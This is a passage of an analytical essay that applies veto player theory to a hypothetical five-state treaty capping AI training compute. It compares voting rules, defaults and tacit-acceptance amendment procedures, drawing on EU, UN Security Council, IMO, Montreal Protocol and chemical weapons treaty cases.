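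Another way is to weight the votes. Hovi and Sprinz cite the International Monetary Fund, where some decisions need 85% of the votes. The United States, with about 17% when they wrote, therefore had a veto without the treaty having to spell one out. Suppose the five states divide 100 votes by their share of the world's AI chips, with 10 each for A and B, 20 for C, 25 for D and 35 for E, and a change needs 80. A and B together can no longer block anything, D and E can each block alone, and C becomes the pivot for loosening. Both ends of the core move up one step.

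| Rule for changing the cap | Who can block | Core |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five votes | Any three states | 26 only |
| Four of five votes | Any two states | 25 to 27 |
| Unanimity | Any one state | 24 to 28 |
| Four of five, and C must agree | C alone, or any two | 25 to 27 |
| Four of five, and E must agree | E alone, or any two | 25 to 28 |
| 80 of 100 weighted votes | D or E alone, or C with A or B | 26 to 28 |

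In this example, weighted votes shift the protected range by a factor of ten in computing power. The shift is towards the states that own the most chips, which are also the states a cap restricts most.

### Why an outdated cap can stay in place

Hovi and Sprinz reject some writers' view that veto player theory restates Underdal's law of the least ambitious program, because under that law the least enthusiastic party always wins. Underdal later narrowed the law to parties that an agreement cannot do without. Even a superpower may not be one of them, since the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases came into force without the United States.

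In veto player theory, the advantage lies with the existing rule, strict or lax, rather than with the least ambitious party. Part of the confusion comes from the word "ambitious", which could mean a large departure from the status quo or extensive cooperation. Hovi and Sprinz choose the second meaning, so they count the British proposal of 1996–97 to limit liability for breaking EU law as less ambitious than doing nothing. The number of parties and the distance between them can enlarge the core in Tsebelis's theory but play no part in Underdal's law.

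Scharpf's joint-decision trap is closer to Tsebelis's account. It can arise in systems where central decisions need the unanimous or nearly unanimous agreement of the member governments. Members can end up unable to agree on an effective policy and no longer free to act alone. Scharpf also found, in German federalism, that unanimity can become a habit where no rule requires it. If delegates to an AI treaty with a four-fifths rule always held out for consensus, the core would in practice run from 24 to 28 instead of 25 to 27.

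We can use the five-state example to estimate how long the trap lasts. Suppose each state ultimately cares about what models can do, so its ideal point falls by a little under half a step a year as algorithms improve. Under the four-fifths rule, a cap of 26 stays in the core until D's ideal point falls from 27 to 26, which takes about two years. Under unanimity, it stays there until E's falls from 28 to 26, which takes more than four years. By then, a run of 10^26 FLOP would produce a model that would have needed 10^28 when the treaty was signed. The states could begin to tighten the cap only once it had become as loose as E had wanted from the start, and then only in the small steps that E would accept.

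Changing the voting rule is one way to break a deadlock. In 1987 the members of what is now the European Union agreed to use qualified majority voting, which they had avoided for years by an informal understanding. Tsebelis credits this change with the hundreds of laws that completed the single market within five years. Hovi and Sprinz describe a smaller case, in which talks on catalytic converters stalled over small cars in the late 1980s. Governments reached an ambitious agreement after the decision rule changed from unanimity to majority voting, though other factors also helped. But governments adopt a new voting rule when they already want more laws, so the rule probably deserves only part of the credit.

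### Evidence from EU treaty conferences

Changes to the EU's own treaties still need every government's approval, so the conferences that negotiate them are a good test of how vetoes limit change. In *In View of Ratification*, Hug and König (2002) studied the conference that produced the 1997 Treaty of Amsterdam. They coded the positions of fifteen governments on 79 proposals, mostly for closer integration, and treated the full list as the opening draft. Seven governments were closer to the existing treaties than to that draft, so it could not have passed. The negotiators dropped 39 proposals, and all fifteen governments preferred the shorter draft to the existing treaties. The United Kingdom, the most reluctant, preferred it by only 1.25 points on a scale where each proposal counts for one.

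The cuts came where the most governments were opposed. Fourteen governments preferred the status quo to a group of nine new policies, on matters such as energy, tourism and sport, and eight of the nine were dropped.

Hug and König also used opinion polls of party supporters to estimate the position of the party whose votes ratification would need in each national parliament. For each policy area in which only the government or only this parliamentary pivot favoured the status quo, the treaty moved just under six points in that state's direction. Where both favoured it, the treaty moved nearly twelve points. The government's effect is largely true by construction, since dropping a proposal automatically benefits whoever opposed it. The parliamentary effect is more informative, because it suggests that people who never attend a treaty negotiation can be veto players in it. The estimates are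 rough because they cover only fifteen states and give every proposal equal weight.

A rival explanation is that large states get what they want. Slapin (2011), in *Veto Power*, tested this on the Amsterdam conference. He compared two predictors of whether a proposal entered the treaty, the number of states that preferred the status quo and the preferences of states weighted by size. These predictors differ most when small states prefer the status quo and large ones want change. The number of states preferring the status quo was the better predictor, however he measured size. Small states sceptical of integration, especially the Nordic countries, got their way most often. Slapin also followed the disputes over voting weights and the number of EU commissioners through several later conferences, where large states again had to defer. He argues that a veto has this force only where a state cannot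 credibly threaten to leave or be threatened with exclusion.

The governments tried a different format in 2002–03, when a convention of more than 200 delegates drafted a constitution for the EU. Its president, the former French president Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, allowed no formal votes and said the convention would work by "consensus". To find out what that meant in practice, König and Slapin (2006), in *From Unanimity to Consensus*, surveyed 90 delegates on 26 issues and measured the distance from each delegate's position to the final text, the status quo and the median delegate's position.

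In a simple example, fifteen delegates hold positions 1 to 15, with the status quo at 1 and the chair at 8. Under unanimity the status quo stays, so the delegates nearest it do best. Under simple majority the chair gets 8, and the delegates nearest the median do best. If thirteen must agree, the pivotal delegate is at 3 and accepts anything up to 5, so it helps to be near either the status quo or the median. In König and Slapin's estimates, a delegate's distance from the outcome rose by 0.34 for each unit of distance from the status quo and by 0.35 for each unit from the median. The population of a delegate's country made no detectable difference. König and Slapin concluded that the convention had worked by a "qualified consensus", more than a majority and less than unanimity.

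The convention changed the rules on 15 of the 26 issues, including some that earlier conferences had failed to settle. But the treaty still had to pass in every member state, and French and Dutch voters rejected it in 2005. The looser rule had let delegates override people who preferred something close to the status quo without removing their vetoes at home. An AI treaty that let a conference amend the cap by qualified majority would run the same risk if each amendment also needed approval from every national parliament.

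Tsebelis (2025), in *Changing the Rules*, has since extended the argument to constitutions. Using case studies and data on more than 100 democracies, he argues that strict amendment rules are necessary for amendments to be rare and minor, whereas some empirical researchers had concluded that the rules matter little or not at all. Strict rules don't guarantee that amendments will be rare, because a country can still amend its constitution often if the people whose consent it needs all want the same changes, just as unanimity wouldn't protect a cap of 26 if all five states wanted 25.

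### Finding the veto players and their preferences

Ganghof (2003), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, accepts that people with vetoes use them, but objects that researchers can nearly always construct a veto player explanation after the event. For example, one study found that the British government had made concessions on pension reform even though it faced no obvious veto player. Its author then made a veto player explanation fit by splitting the government into several players.

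Veto players are easier to identify in treaties because the texts list who must consent. The lists can still miss some, as the 2005 referendums on the EU Constitutional Treaty showed. Anyone analysing an AI treaty would have to decide in advance whether a legislature, court or defence ministry counts as a separate player.

Preferences are harder to establish, since researchers usually infer them from the same behaviour they want to explain. Ganghof's main example is Tsebelis's own test on labour laws in western Europe, which found that the most divided governments passed about one law fewer than single-party governments. The result loses statistical significance without four unusual governments. The test also used expert ratings on a general left–right scale to measure each party's position, and Ganghof suspects that if it had failed, everyone would have blamed the ratings and kept the theory.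 He regards Tsebelis's work as a coherent framework that needs further assumptions before anyone can test it. The studies of EU conferences answer part of this criticism because they used information about positions from sources other than the outcome. König and Slapin, for instance, collected their survey before the governments adopted the text.

Preferences can also change, and a cap inside the core is sure to be safe only while they stay the same. After the United States cut its tax rates in 1986, left-wing governments in Australia and New Zealand made large cuts too. Tsebelis attributed the speed of these reforms to the small number of veto players. Ganghof thinks that finance ministers and their potential domestic opponents had changed their minds about what high rates would do. A state's ideal cap likewise depends on what it believes models of a given size can do. If a serious accident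 lowered every ideal point in the example by two steps, the core would run from 23 to 25, and four states would vote to tighten the cap of 26 although no state had lost its veto.

Ganghof also questions the assumption that a player accepts any improvement, however small. An opposition party may reject a bill it mildly likes because the government would get the credit. He measures this with a "sacrifice ratio", the largest distance from its ideal point that a player will tolerate, divided by the distance from that ideal point to the status quo. Tsebelis in effect assumes a ratio of one. If each of the five states instead had a ratio of 0.6, perhaps because its government must show voters a clear win, a default of 24.5 would lead B to reject anything above 25.3 and E to reject anything below 25.9. No proposal could satisfy both. Every cap between 24 and 28 would then be immovable under the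 four-fifths rule, the same range as under unanimity. Rivalry between governments could therefore cancel the benefit of a more flexible voting rule.

The most sweeping assumption is that players don't trade one issue for another. Tsebelis deliberately leaves out such deals because they can make almost any outcome acceptable to everyone. Hug and König cite research showing that EU governments rarely trade across policy areas at treaty conferences, which gives the assumption some support. Governments negotiating over AI might trade more readily, since access to chips is an obvious thing to offer in return for a vote on the cap.

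Such a deal would still be worth making only if the states that want a looser cap care about it more than the states in the middle do. Suppose D and E want to loosen the cap from 26 to 27. Each would gain one step, but they need the votes of B and C, which would each lose one. If all four value a step equally, compensating B and C would use up everything D and E gained.

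## How the default decides which side holds the veto

Under the four-fifths rule, any two of the five states can block a change, whatever the default, but the default determines which states would want to. With a default of 26, three states vote against a cap one step tighter. With a default of 28, only E votes against such a cap, and E loses, although its vote and ideal point are the same in both cases.

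The voting rule determines how many states can block a proposal, but which of them have a reason to do so depends on the default. A cap inside the core is safe only if it stays in force after a failed vote. To tell whom the rule protects, a reader therefore needs to know both how many votes the treaty requires and what happens when a vote fails.

### Five defaults and two proposers

The table applies five defaults to the same five states. Either A or E, the two states furthest apart, makes a single proposal, which the others can accept or reject but not amend. Each entry is the resulting cap.

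| If the vote fails, the cap | A proposes, four of five | E proposes, four of five | A proposes, unanimity | E proposes, unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stays at 26 | 26 | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| slips to 28 | 26 | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| tightens to 24 | 24 | 26 | 24 | 24 |
| lapses (valued as 30) | 24 | 28 | 26 | 28 |
| tightens to 22 | 24 | 28 | 24 | 26 |

Under the four-fifths rule, neither A nor E can move the cap if the default keeps it at 26, so the right to propose doesn't help either of them. If the default raises the cap to 28, E already has what it wants and proposes nothing. A wants a tighter cap but needs D's vote, and D will accept nothing tighter than 26. A default of 24 works the same way in reverse.

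Defaults of 24 and 28 are mild in that each is some state's favourite cap, but each moves the final cap towards itself. Replacing 24 with 28 loosens the final cap by two steps, whether A or E proposes.

Defaults of 22 and 30 both fall outside the range of caps the five states want. Although they are eight powers of ten apart, they produce the same results, 24 if A proposes and 28 if E does. When a lapse is valued as 30, D loses 3 whether A's proposal of 24 passes or fails, so it votes for 24 along with B and C, and E is one vote short of blocking it. Likewise, with a default of 22, B loses 3 whether E's proposal of 28 passes or fails, so it votes for 28.

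A mild default thus favours the side it leans toward, while an extreme one favours whoever proposes. An extreme default may appeal to drafters because it would probably force the parties to agree, but they would agree on the proposer's terms. If A and E are equally likely to hold the right to propose, no state does better on average under either extreme default than under a cap that stays at 26, and B, C and D do worse.

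Unanimity strengthens the mild defaults and weakens the extreme ones. E alone can block any move away from 28, and A alone can block any move away from 24, so either default stands no matter who proposes. When the default is extreme, the proposer now needs the consent of the state at the opposite end. The proposer gets everything it wants only if the default is at least as extreme as 20 or 32.

Valuing a lapse at 30 assumes that states without a joint cap would race, and that the race would carry all of them, including E, to a hundred times the limit E would have chosen. The first version of the example used 28, E's own limit. If the largest training runs grew fivefold a year, they would take almost five years to get from the largest that Epoch AI lists to 10^30 FLOP, so a lapse is that bad only for states that look several years ahead and expect nothing else to stop the growth.

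The assumed value of a lapse matters most to A. When A proposes under the four-fifths rule, it gets 26 if a lapse is worth 28, 25 if it is worth 29, and 24 if it is worth 30. When E proposes, it gets 28 in all three cases. E therefore has an interest in playing down the dangers of a world without a treaty, and A has an interest in playing them up, whatever either believes.

### Iraq and the reverse veto

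The United Nations Security Council has used the same voting rule under several different defaults, so it is a good case for studying the default's effect. A resolution needs votes from nine of the fifteen members, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it.

In August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the Council imposed a trade embargo on Iraq by thirteen votes to none, with Cuba and Yemen abstaining. Any permanent member could have vetoed the embargo. Once it was in place, ending it required another resolution, which any permanent member could also veto. As Hovi and Sprinz put it, imposing the sanctions moved the final word from the sceptics to the supporters. In 1993 the legal scholar David Caron called this power to keep a measure in place a "reverse veto".

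The conditions for ending the embargo strengthened the veto. According to MERIP (1995), a research group on the Middle East, the resolutions were ambiguous about what Iraq had to do, so each permanent member could decide for itself whether Iraq had done it. The five kept their differences in the background for the first years after the war, but these sharpened after late 1993, when Iraq stopped discussing limited oil sales and, with encouragement from France and Russia, pressed for the full lifting of sanctions. France and Russia could not get the sanctions lifted while another permanent member was opposed. The United States and the United Kingdom wanted to keep up the pressure, and they could do so by refusing to lift the sanctions, without a majority or a new resolution.

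France and Russia were in roughly the same position as E when the cap stays at 26, because their veto could stop the sanctions from getting tighter but could not loosen them. The same logic applies beyond sanctions. Hovi and Sprinz mention French support for farm subsidies, which one determined government can protect once they exist. They also mention the UN climate convention, which works by unanimity and where even the United States appears unable to take the issue off the international agenda.

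### A third of the votes in the wildlife trade convention

No state has a veto in CITES, but a minority can hold a rule in place there as well. Adding a species to Appendix I, which bans all trade in it, takes two-thirds of the parties present and voting, and so does removing one. Just over a third of the votes can therefore keep a species on the list or keep one off it.

If 150 parties vote, for example, listing a species takes 100 votes. If it gets exactly 100, the 50 opponents need 50 more votes to remove it later, so half of those who supported the ban must change their minds. Under simple majority, a species listed by 76 votes to 74 would come off the list as soon as two parties switched sides. The International Whaling Commission's three-quarters majority makes reversal harder still, at least for members that stay bound by its decisions.

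The rule itself favors neither trade nor protection. It benefits conservationists when a species is already listed and trading states when it is not, so the advantage goes to whichever side won the first vote. Hovi and Sprinz use CITES as evidence against the "law of the least ambitious program", because the states that want the most regulation can prevail there even as a minority.

### Aid to Syria and the renewal deadline

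An end date can stop a measure from outlasting its support, and many arms control treaties have one. But it also lets sceptics end the measure by blocking its renewal, as the Security Council's members found over Syria.

In 2014 the Council authorised the UN to deliver aid across Syria's borders, without the government's consent, to areas outside its control. Each authorisation ran for a fixed term, and unless the Council renewed it, aid convoys would again need permission from Damascus. Russia, the Syrian government's ally, could block renewal alone with its veto.

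On 20 December 2019, Belgium, Germany and Kuwait proposed to keep three of the four border crossings open for another year. Security Council Report (2020), an independent publication, records thirteen votes in favour and vetoes from China and Russia. A rival Russian draft also failed because too few members supported it. The mandate was due to expire on 10 January 2020.

The supporters of aid still had three crossings in the text they circulated on 9 January, but they removed the third, Al Yarubiyah, on the day of the vote to get the resolution through, according to Security Council Report's *February 2020 Monthly Forecast* (2020). The resolution passed by eleven votes to none, with China, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States abstaining. UN News' *Security Council beats midnight deadline, renews Syria cross-border aid in contentious vote* reported that it halved both the number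 of crossings and the length of the authorisation, which fell to six months. The shorter term also meant that Russia could use its veto again sooner. A UN Security Council (2020) draft for the following renewal kept only one crossing, Bab al-Hawa.

By July 2023 the Council was arguing only about the Bab al-Hawa crossing. The mandate ran out on 10 July. The United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Two Draft Resolutions Aimed at Renewing Cross-Border Humanitarian Operations* records that the next day thirteen members voted for a nine-month extension proposed by Brazil and Switzerland, China abstained and Russia vetoed it. Russia's own six-month draft got two votes. Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2023) describes how these two failures closed a nine-year-old aid mechanism that nearly the whole Council wanted to keep.

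This resembles the five-state example under unanimity with a default of 28. The side that the lapse favours needs no allies, and the others can only offer it less and less until it accepts. The fit isn't exact, because if Russia had simply preferred no mandate, it would have vetoed the renewal in January 2020 instead of abstaining. Either it preferred a small mandate to none or it did not want the blame for ending one. The proposers then offered the least that Russia would accept, as a setter does in the Romer–Rosenthal model. In 2023 they misjudged that minimum, or Russia had raised it. The visible gap between the drafts was only three months, but Russia also wanted more aid to travel across the front lines inside Syria, which would have put the shipments under the government's control.

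A short extension would have given both sides more time. PBS's *UN ends aid to northwest Syria from Turkey* reported that Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzia, ruled one out, saying the Council could have Russia's draft or no crossing at all. A stopgap saved the five states from a default of 22 because none of them, not even A, preferred 22 to 26. A stopgap gives no protection when the state that benefits from the default can also veto the stopgap.

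### Iran and the snapback

In 2015 Iran agreed with the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, Germany and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The negotiators had to decide how the UN sanctions could come back if Iran broke the agreement. Under the Council's ordinary procedure, restoring them would take a new resolution, which Russia or China could veto, letting Iran keep the relief even if it broke the agreement.

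Resolution 2231, which put the deal into effect at the UN, changed what the Council would vote on. Any state party to the deal could notify the Council that Iran was in serious breach. The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If that resolution failed, the old sanctions would return, a process diplomats called the snapback. Passing a resolution still took nine votes and no veto, but now a veto could only bring sanctions back. Russia and China gave up their power to protect Iran with a veto, and the United Kingdom, France and the United States each gained the power to end its sanctions relief.

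Britain, France and Germany used the mechanism on 28 August 2025, The Algemeiner's *UN Security Council Decides Not to Lift Iran Sanctions* (2025) reported. On 19 September the Council voted on whether to keep the sanctions lifted. Four members voted in favour (Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia), nine voted against, and two abstained (Guyana and South Korea), according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. A week later Russia and China asked for a six-month delay and lost by the same margin. The sanctions were due to return at 8 p.m. New York time on 27 September, according to Reuters' *Russian and Chinese push to delay return of Iran sanctions fails* (2025).

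The relief won only four of the nine votes it needed, so no permanent member had to rely on a veto. The default still decided the outcome, because the same fifteen governments with the same opinions would have left the sanctions lifted under the Council's ordinary procedure. That procedure would have required a resolution to restore the sanctions, and Russia or China could have vetoed it even if all nine opponents of relief had voted for it. Some of the nine might not have, since several said they wanted more diplomacy.

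The European states also used the default as a threat. They offered to extend the resolution, which would delay the snapback, if Iran resumed cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), addressed concerns about its uranium stockpile and returned to serious negotiations. Under this threat, Iran signed an agreement with the agency on 9 September, but that did not satisfy the European states. The French delegate called Europe's demands minimal and said that Iran still had not disclosed the location of 450 kilograms of enriched uranium.

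The snapback power was due to expire with Resolution 2231 on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal took effect. Because the procedure took 30 days, the Europeans had to start it by mid-September or lose their leverage. The Russian and Chinese draft would have moved the expiry date to April 2026.

The setter model assumes that everyone agrees on what the default is, but here they did not. The British delegate said that the procedure required only a notification from one party to the deal. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, the Russian delegate replied that "there has been no snapback and there will be no snapback", and that the resolution would simply end in October. Iran's foreign minister called any revival of the sanctions null and void.

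If Russia and China do not treat the sanctions as binding, restoring them would hurt Iran less, and the Europeans could not expect Iran to give up as much to avoid them. The same would apply to a compute cap that tightened automatically to 22. B would accept a very loose proposal to escape that cap only if it expected D and E to obey the cap. A default that the most reluctant parties would ignore is a weak threat, and it may also damage the treaty if a vote fails.

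For the states that accept the snapback as valid, the Council is again in the position it was in with Iraq. The restored sanctions continue without renewal, and any permanent member can veto a resolution to lift them.

### Russian assets and the end of six-monthly renewal

In December 2025 the European Union changed the default during the dispute. It had frozen the Russian central bank's assets after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Kreilinger's *Article 122 TFEU* (2025) explains that all 27 governments had to agree every six months to prolong the freeze, along with the EU's other sanctions. If one refused, the freeze would lapse and Russia could recover its money, which was worth $247 billion according to NV's *EU tightens grip on frozen Russian assets, bypassing Hungary* (2025). No government refused, but each renewal gave Hungary or Slovakia a chance to threaten a veto.

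The new rule rests on Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, which lets the Council of the EU, made up of ministers from the member states, take economic emergency measures by qualified majority. *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025) prohibits any transfer of the assets and sets no expiry date. The European Commission must review the ban by the end of 2026 and every year after that. The measures are to end when Russia has stopped the war, has paid Ukraine enough reparations for reconstruction, and no longer poses a serious risk to the EU's economy. But they end only if the Commission proposes an amendment and the Council adopts it, again by qualified majority.

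A qualified majority is at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Before 12 December, a single government could end the freeze. Now a government that wants to end it has to persuade the Commission to propose doing so and then win the support of more than half of the other governments. The Commission is a gatekeeper, as E was when it alone could propose a new cap and preferred to propose nothing.

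The governments changed both the voting rule and the default, though either change alone would have stopped Hungary from ending the freeze. If the EU had kept the six-monthly renewals but decided them by qualified majority, one refusal would not have blocked renewal. If it had kept unanimity but made the freeze open-ended, Hungary could not have ended it alone, but any one government could have used a reverse veto to keep the assets frozen after the other 26 wanted to return them. Because the EU made both changes, a large majority could still end the freeze.

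The governments that wanted to hold the assets gained most, and the effect went beyond the EU. An early draft of an American-backed peace plan would have put part of the money into reconstruction projects led by the United States, which would have taken half the profits. While the freeze depended on unanimous renewal, one sympathetic government could have released the assets for such a plan by vetoing renewal, over the objections of the rest.

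Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, called the step unlawful. Belgium, where most of the assets are, agreed to it, but Belgium, Italy, Bulgaria and Malta reportedly added a statement that it should not become a precedent for avoiding unanimity in foreign policy. Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) argued that the freeze is still a foreign policy measure and that the article gives the EU no power to adopt it. The regulation's justification is that money returned to Russia would pay for further attacks and sabotage, which would damage the EU's economy. The Russian central bank has challenged the transfer ban in court. РАПСИ's *Суд ЕС расширил число сторон в деле о заморозке активов ЦБ России* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the EU's court let twelve member states and the Commission join the case. If the court annuls the regulation, the open-ended default will end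 too.

Kreilinger also expects that the governments that lost this veto may retaliate by using the vetoes they still have on EU decisions that require unanimity. The five-state example leaves out this kind of retaliation.

### How governments come to choose a default

Governments bargained over every one of these defaults, so the defaults partly reflect power that existed before them. The United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015) records that the Council adopted the resolution unanimously, so Russia and China both voted for the snapback. If the talks had failed in 2015, the existing sanctions would have continued, and the United States, Britain or France could have kept them in place indefinitely. The snapback in 2025 gave those three states back a power they had agreed to suspend. In the Syrian case, Russia's veto came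 first, and the short renewal was a concession to it. The EU could replace its default because a large majority already wanted the assets to stay frozen and had found a legal basis for outvoting the rest.

A clean test would need defaults that vary for reasons unrelated to the parties' strength. Oregon's school districts came close to providing one, because their fallbacks depended on what they had spent in 1916. No treaty provides anything similar, so the best substitute is to compare the same states under different defaults. Russia had the same veto in the votes on Syria in 2023 and on Iran in 2025. Its own draft on Syria got only two votes, but the result was the closure it had threatened. The draft it proposed with China on Iran got four votes, and Russia lost. The default can explain why Russia lost with the larger minority. But the two disputes differed in other ways, and Russia may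 have cared more about Syria, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

The known cases are also a biased sample. Much of a default's effect occurs without a vote, because the weaker side foresees what would happen and settles beforehand. Public failures therefore probably overrepresent disputes in which someone misjudged the other side or wanted others to be blamed.

The five-state example can show how prior power affects the choice of a default. Suppose the states have no treaty yet and are choosing a default for their first one. Changing the cap will take four votes of five, and A and E are equally likely to hold the right to propose. If the default is 28, the results in the table imply that A loses an average of 3 and E an average of 1. If it is 24, the figures are reversed. If the old cap of 26 continues, both lose 2.

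Without a treaty, which again counts as 30, E loses 2 and A loses 6. E would rather have no treaty than one with a default of 24, so it can credibly threaten not to sign. A cannot make the same threat against a default of 28, because it would lose only 3 under that treaty. If E holds out for a default of 28, A is therefore better off signing.

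## Rules under which silence counts as consent

Besides a number, an old rule or an expiry date, the five states could choose a default under which any newly proposed cap takes effect unless enough of them object in time. A state that does nothing under such a silence rule helps the new cap, whereas under the other defaults inaction favours whatever the treaty already provides. Shipping states have changed most of their technical rules this way for about fifty years. In 2025 they clashed over whether to use the procedure for a global price on ships' greenhouse gas emissions.

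### From the vote to entry into force

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted silence rules because governments were slow to accept amendments. Amendments to its 1960 convention on safety at sea, known as SOLAS, needed explicit acceptance, meaning two-thirds of the parties had to notify the IMO that they accepted. According to IMO's *Conventions*, states adopted six sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, and none received enough acceptances to enter into force. In 1974 states wrote all six into a new convention, so the missing acceptances were probably due more to slow paperwork than to opposition.

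The new convention used tacit acceptance, under which an amendment takes effect on a set date unless enough parties object. So did the *International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships* (1973), known as MARPOL. Its Article 16 sets out the usual procedure for changing the technical annexes:

1. A party proposes an amendment, and the IMO circulates it at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
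2. The parties adopt it by two-thirds of those present and voting.
3. An objection period of at least ten months begins. The amendment fails if a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage.
4. Otherwise the amendment counts as accepted. Six months later it binds every party except those that have declared that they do not accept it or must first approve it expressly.

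The shortest time from vote to entry into force is 16 months, though the IMO says amendments under tacit acceptance usually take 18 to 24 months. In one routine case, an amendment on garbage from ships would count as accepted on 1 February 2005 unless enough parties objected. University of Oregon's *Amendments To the Appendix to Annex V* records that no party objected, and the amendment entered into force on 1 August.

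Article 16 also lets the body that adopts an amendment require explicit acceptance for it. Two-thirds of the parties, with at least half of the world's shipping tonnage, must then accept the amendment before it can take effect. Tacit acceptance is therefore a default that the adopting body can override for any amendment.

### What it takes to object

Suppose a technical panel can propose new caps for the five states, and a proposed cap takes effect unless at least two states object. If a state loses nothing by objecting, this rule gives the same results as a four-fifths vote, because the states that would have voted no will object instead. Caps between 25 and 27 are as secure as before.

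To object in practice, a government has to notice the proposal, settle its position among its ministries and sign a formal refusal before the deadline. Suppose a state considers this burden as bad as losing half a step on the cap, and the panel proposes tightening the cap from 26 to 25. C, D and E would each lose one step, so each would object if that alone would stop the change. But a single objection does not block the proposal. If C expects D and E to stay silent, it does best to stay silent too, and the same holds for D and E. If all three stay silent, the cap falls to 25 although they are a majority of the five states.

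If C and D can rely on each other, both object, the cap stays at 26, and E benefits without objecting. A reluctant state needs at least one ally that it trusts to act in time. If a single objection were enough, it wouldn't need an ally, since C, D and E would each rather object than accept a cap of 25.

Small changes can pass even when the opponents are well organised. Suppose again that better algorithms lower each state's ideal point by about 0.48 of a step a year. After one year the panel proposes lowering the cap from 26 to 25.52 to keep its effect constant. This would leave D and E each 0.48 worse off, and they would have blocked it in a four-fifths vote. But objecting would hurt each of them by more than 0.48, so they let it pass. If the panel instead waits two years and proposes a cut of 0.95, D and E have reason to object together, and the cap may stay at 26.

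Regular updates could therefore avoid some of the deadlock that unanimity or a four-fifths rule would produce. But a panel that sympathised with E could also loosen the cap by just under half a step without A, B or C objecting. A silence rule gives more power to whoever writes the proposals, so treaty drafters adopting one should worry at least as much about who sits on the panel as about how many objections block a proposal.

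### Ozone, chemical weapons and the seabed

Other treaties use stronger or weaker versions of the same idea. The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, lets its parties change the size and timing of cuts in chemicals it already controls. The protocol's text, as published by Japan's economy ministry, METI, requires six months' notice and every effort at consensus, with a two-thirds vote as a last resort. The University of Oregon's *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol* quotes the next paragraph, under which the decision binds all parties and normally enters into force six months after they receive notice.

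A party that loses the vote on an adjustment has no later chance to object, so this is strictly speaking a majority rule, not a silence rule. The five-state example uses a majority rule throughout, since four votes for a new cap also bind the fifth state.

The Montreal parties also changed whose agreement the vote requires. Originally, the two-thirds had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled substances. This resembled weighting votes on a compute cap by each state's share of AI chips, and it gave the largest consumers the most power to block cuts. An amendment published by UNEP, the UN Environment Programme, replaced this test with separate majorities among the developing countries that have special terms under the protocol and among all other parties, so half of either group can now block a cut.

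The Chemical Weapons Convention is closer to a true silence rule. *Article XV Amendments* separates changes to the convention's annexes, which include its lists of controlled chemicals, from amendments to the treaty itself. When the 41-member Executive Council recommends an annex change, the change counts as approved if no party objects within 90 days. A single objection sends the proposal to the full conference of the parties rather than defeating it. The conference can decide by a two-thirds majority if it fails to reach consensus.

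The parties first changed the list of chemicals after the 2018 poisonings with a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury and Amesbury, England. In January 2019 the Council recommended adding a group of such agents to Schedule 1, the strictest list. One state objected within the 90 days, according to the conference decision published by the Government of Canada. The conference then took up the matter and in November adopted two changes, one proposed by Canada, the Netherlands and the United States and the other by Russia, according to China Daily. Without the objection, the Council's change would have counted as approved in April, so the objection delayed it by about seven months. The objection may also have helped the objector get a broader package, though one could have emerged anyway.

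The rule for mining the international seabed favours approval most strongly. Under a 1994 agreement on the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, an expert commission reviews each plan to explore or mine a site. If it recommends approval, the 36-member Council of the International Seabed Authority can reject the plan only by two-thirds of those voting, including a majority in each of four groups of members, called chambers. If the Council takes no decision within a set period, normally 60 days, the plan counts as approved.

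Three of the chambers have only four members each. If two members of one of these chambers refuse to vote for rejection, the rejection fails and the plan goes ahead, even if every other member of the Council opposes it. A few states can therefore bring about a change, just as a permanent member of the Security Council could keep the sanctions on Iraq in place. The plan can go ahead this way only if the commission has recommended it. Otherwise, the Council has to approve it under its ordinary voting rules.

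| Rule | First step | If nobody acts afterwards | What can stop the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MARPOL annexes | Two-thirds of parties voting adopt it | In force 16 months after adoption, at the earliest | Objections from a third of the parties, or from parties with half the world's tonnage |
| Montreal adjustments | Consensus, or two-thirds with a majority in both groups | In force six months after notice | Nothing after the vote |
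| Chemical weapons annexes | Executive Council recommends it | Approved after 90 days | One objection sends it to the full conference |
| Seabed mining plans | Expert commission recommends it | Approved after about 60 days | Two-thirds of the Council, with a majority in every chamber |

### How common each kind of amendment rule is

A study of 691 multilateral environmental agreements signed between 1857 and 2015 found that 335 had their own rules for amendment. Some had several, such as one for the main text and another for an annex, for a total of 491 procedures. The study sorted these by whether one state can block a change and whether a state that objects can opt out of it.

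| Type | How it works | Share of procedures | Average amendments per treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard veto | Every party must consent, and the change binds them all | About 33% | 0.87 |
| Soft veto | Every party must agree to adoption, but each can decline to accept the change afterwards | 20% | 0.62 |
| Soft majority | A qualified majority adopts the change, and a reluctant state can stay out | 39% | 2.75 |
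| Hard majority | A qualified majority adopts the change, and a reluctant state must accept it or leave | 6% | 1.40 |

MARPOL's annex procedure is a soft majority procedure, as are 53% of the procedures written specifically for annexes. Montreal adjustments fit the rare hard majority type. Only 16 of the 491 procedures could bind a state to an amendment it had refused, and most of those covered minor or narrow matters. The four types do not separate tacit from explicit acceptance, so these figures do not show the share of treaties that treat silence as consent.

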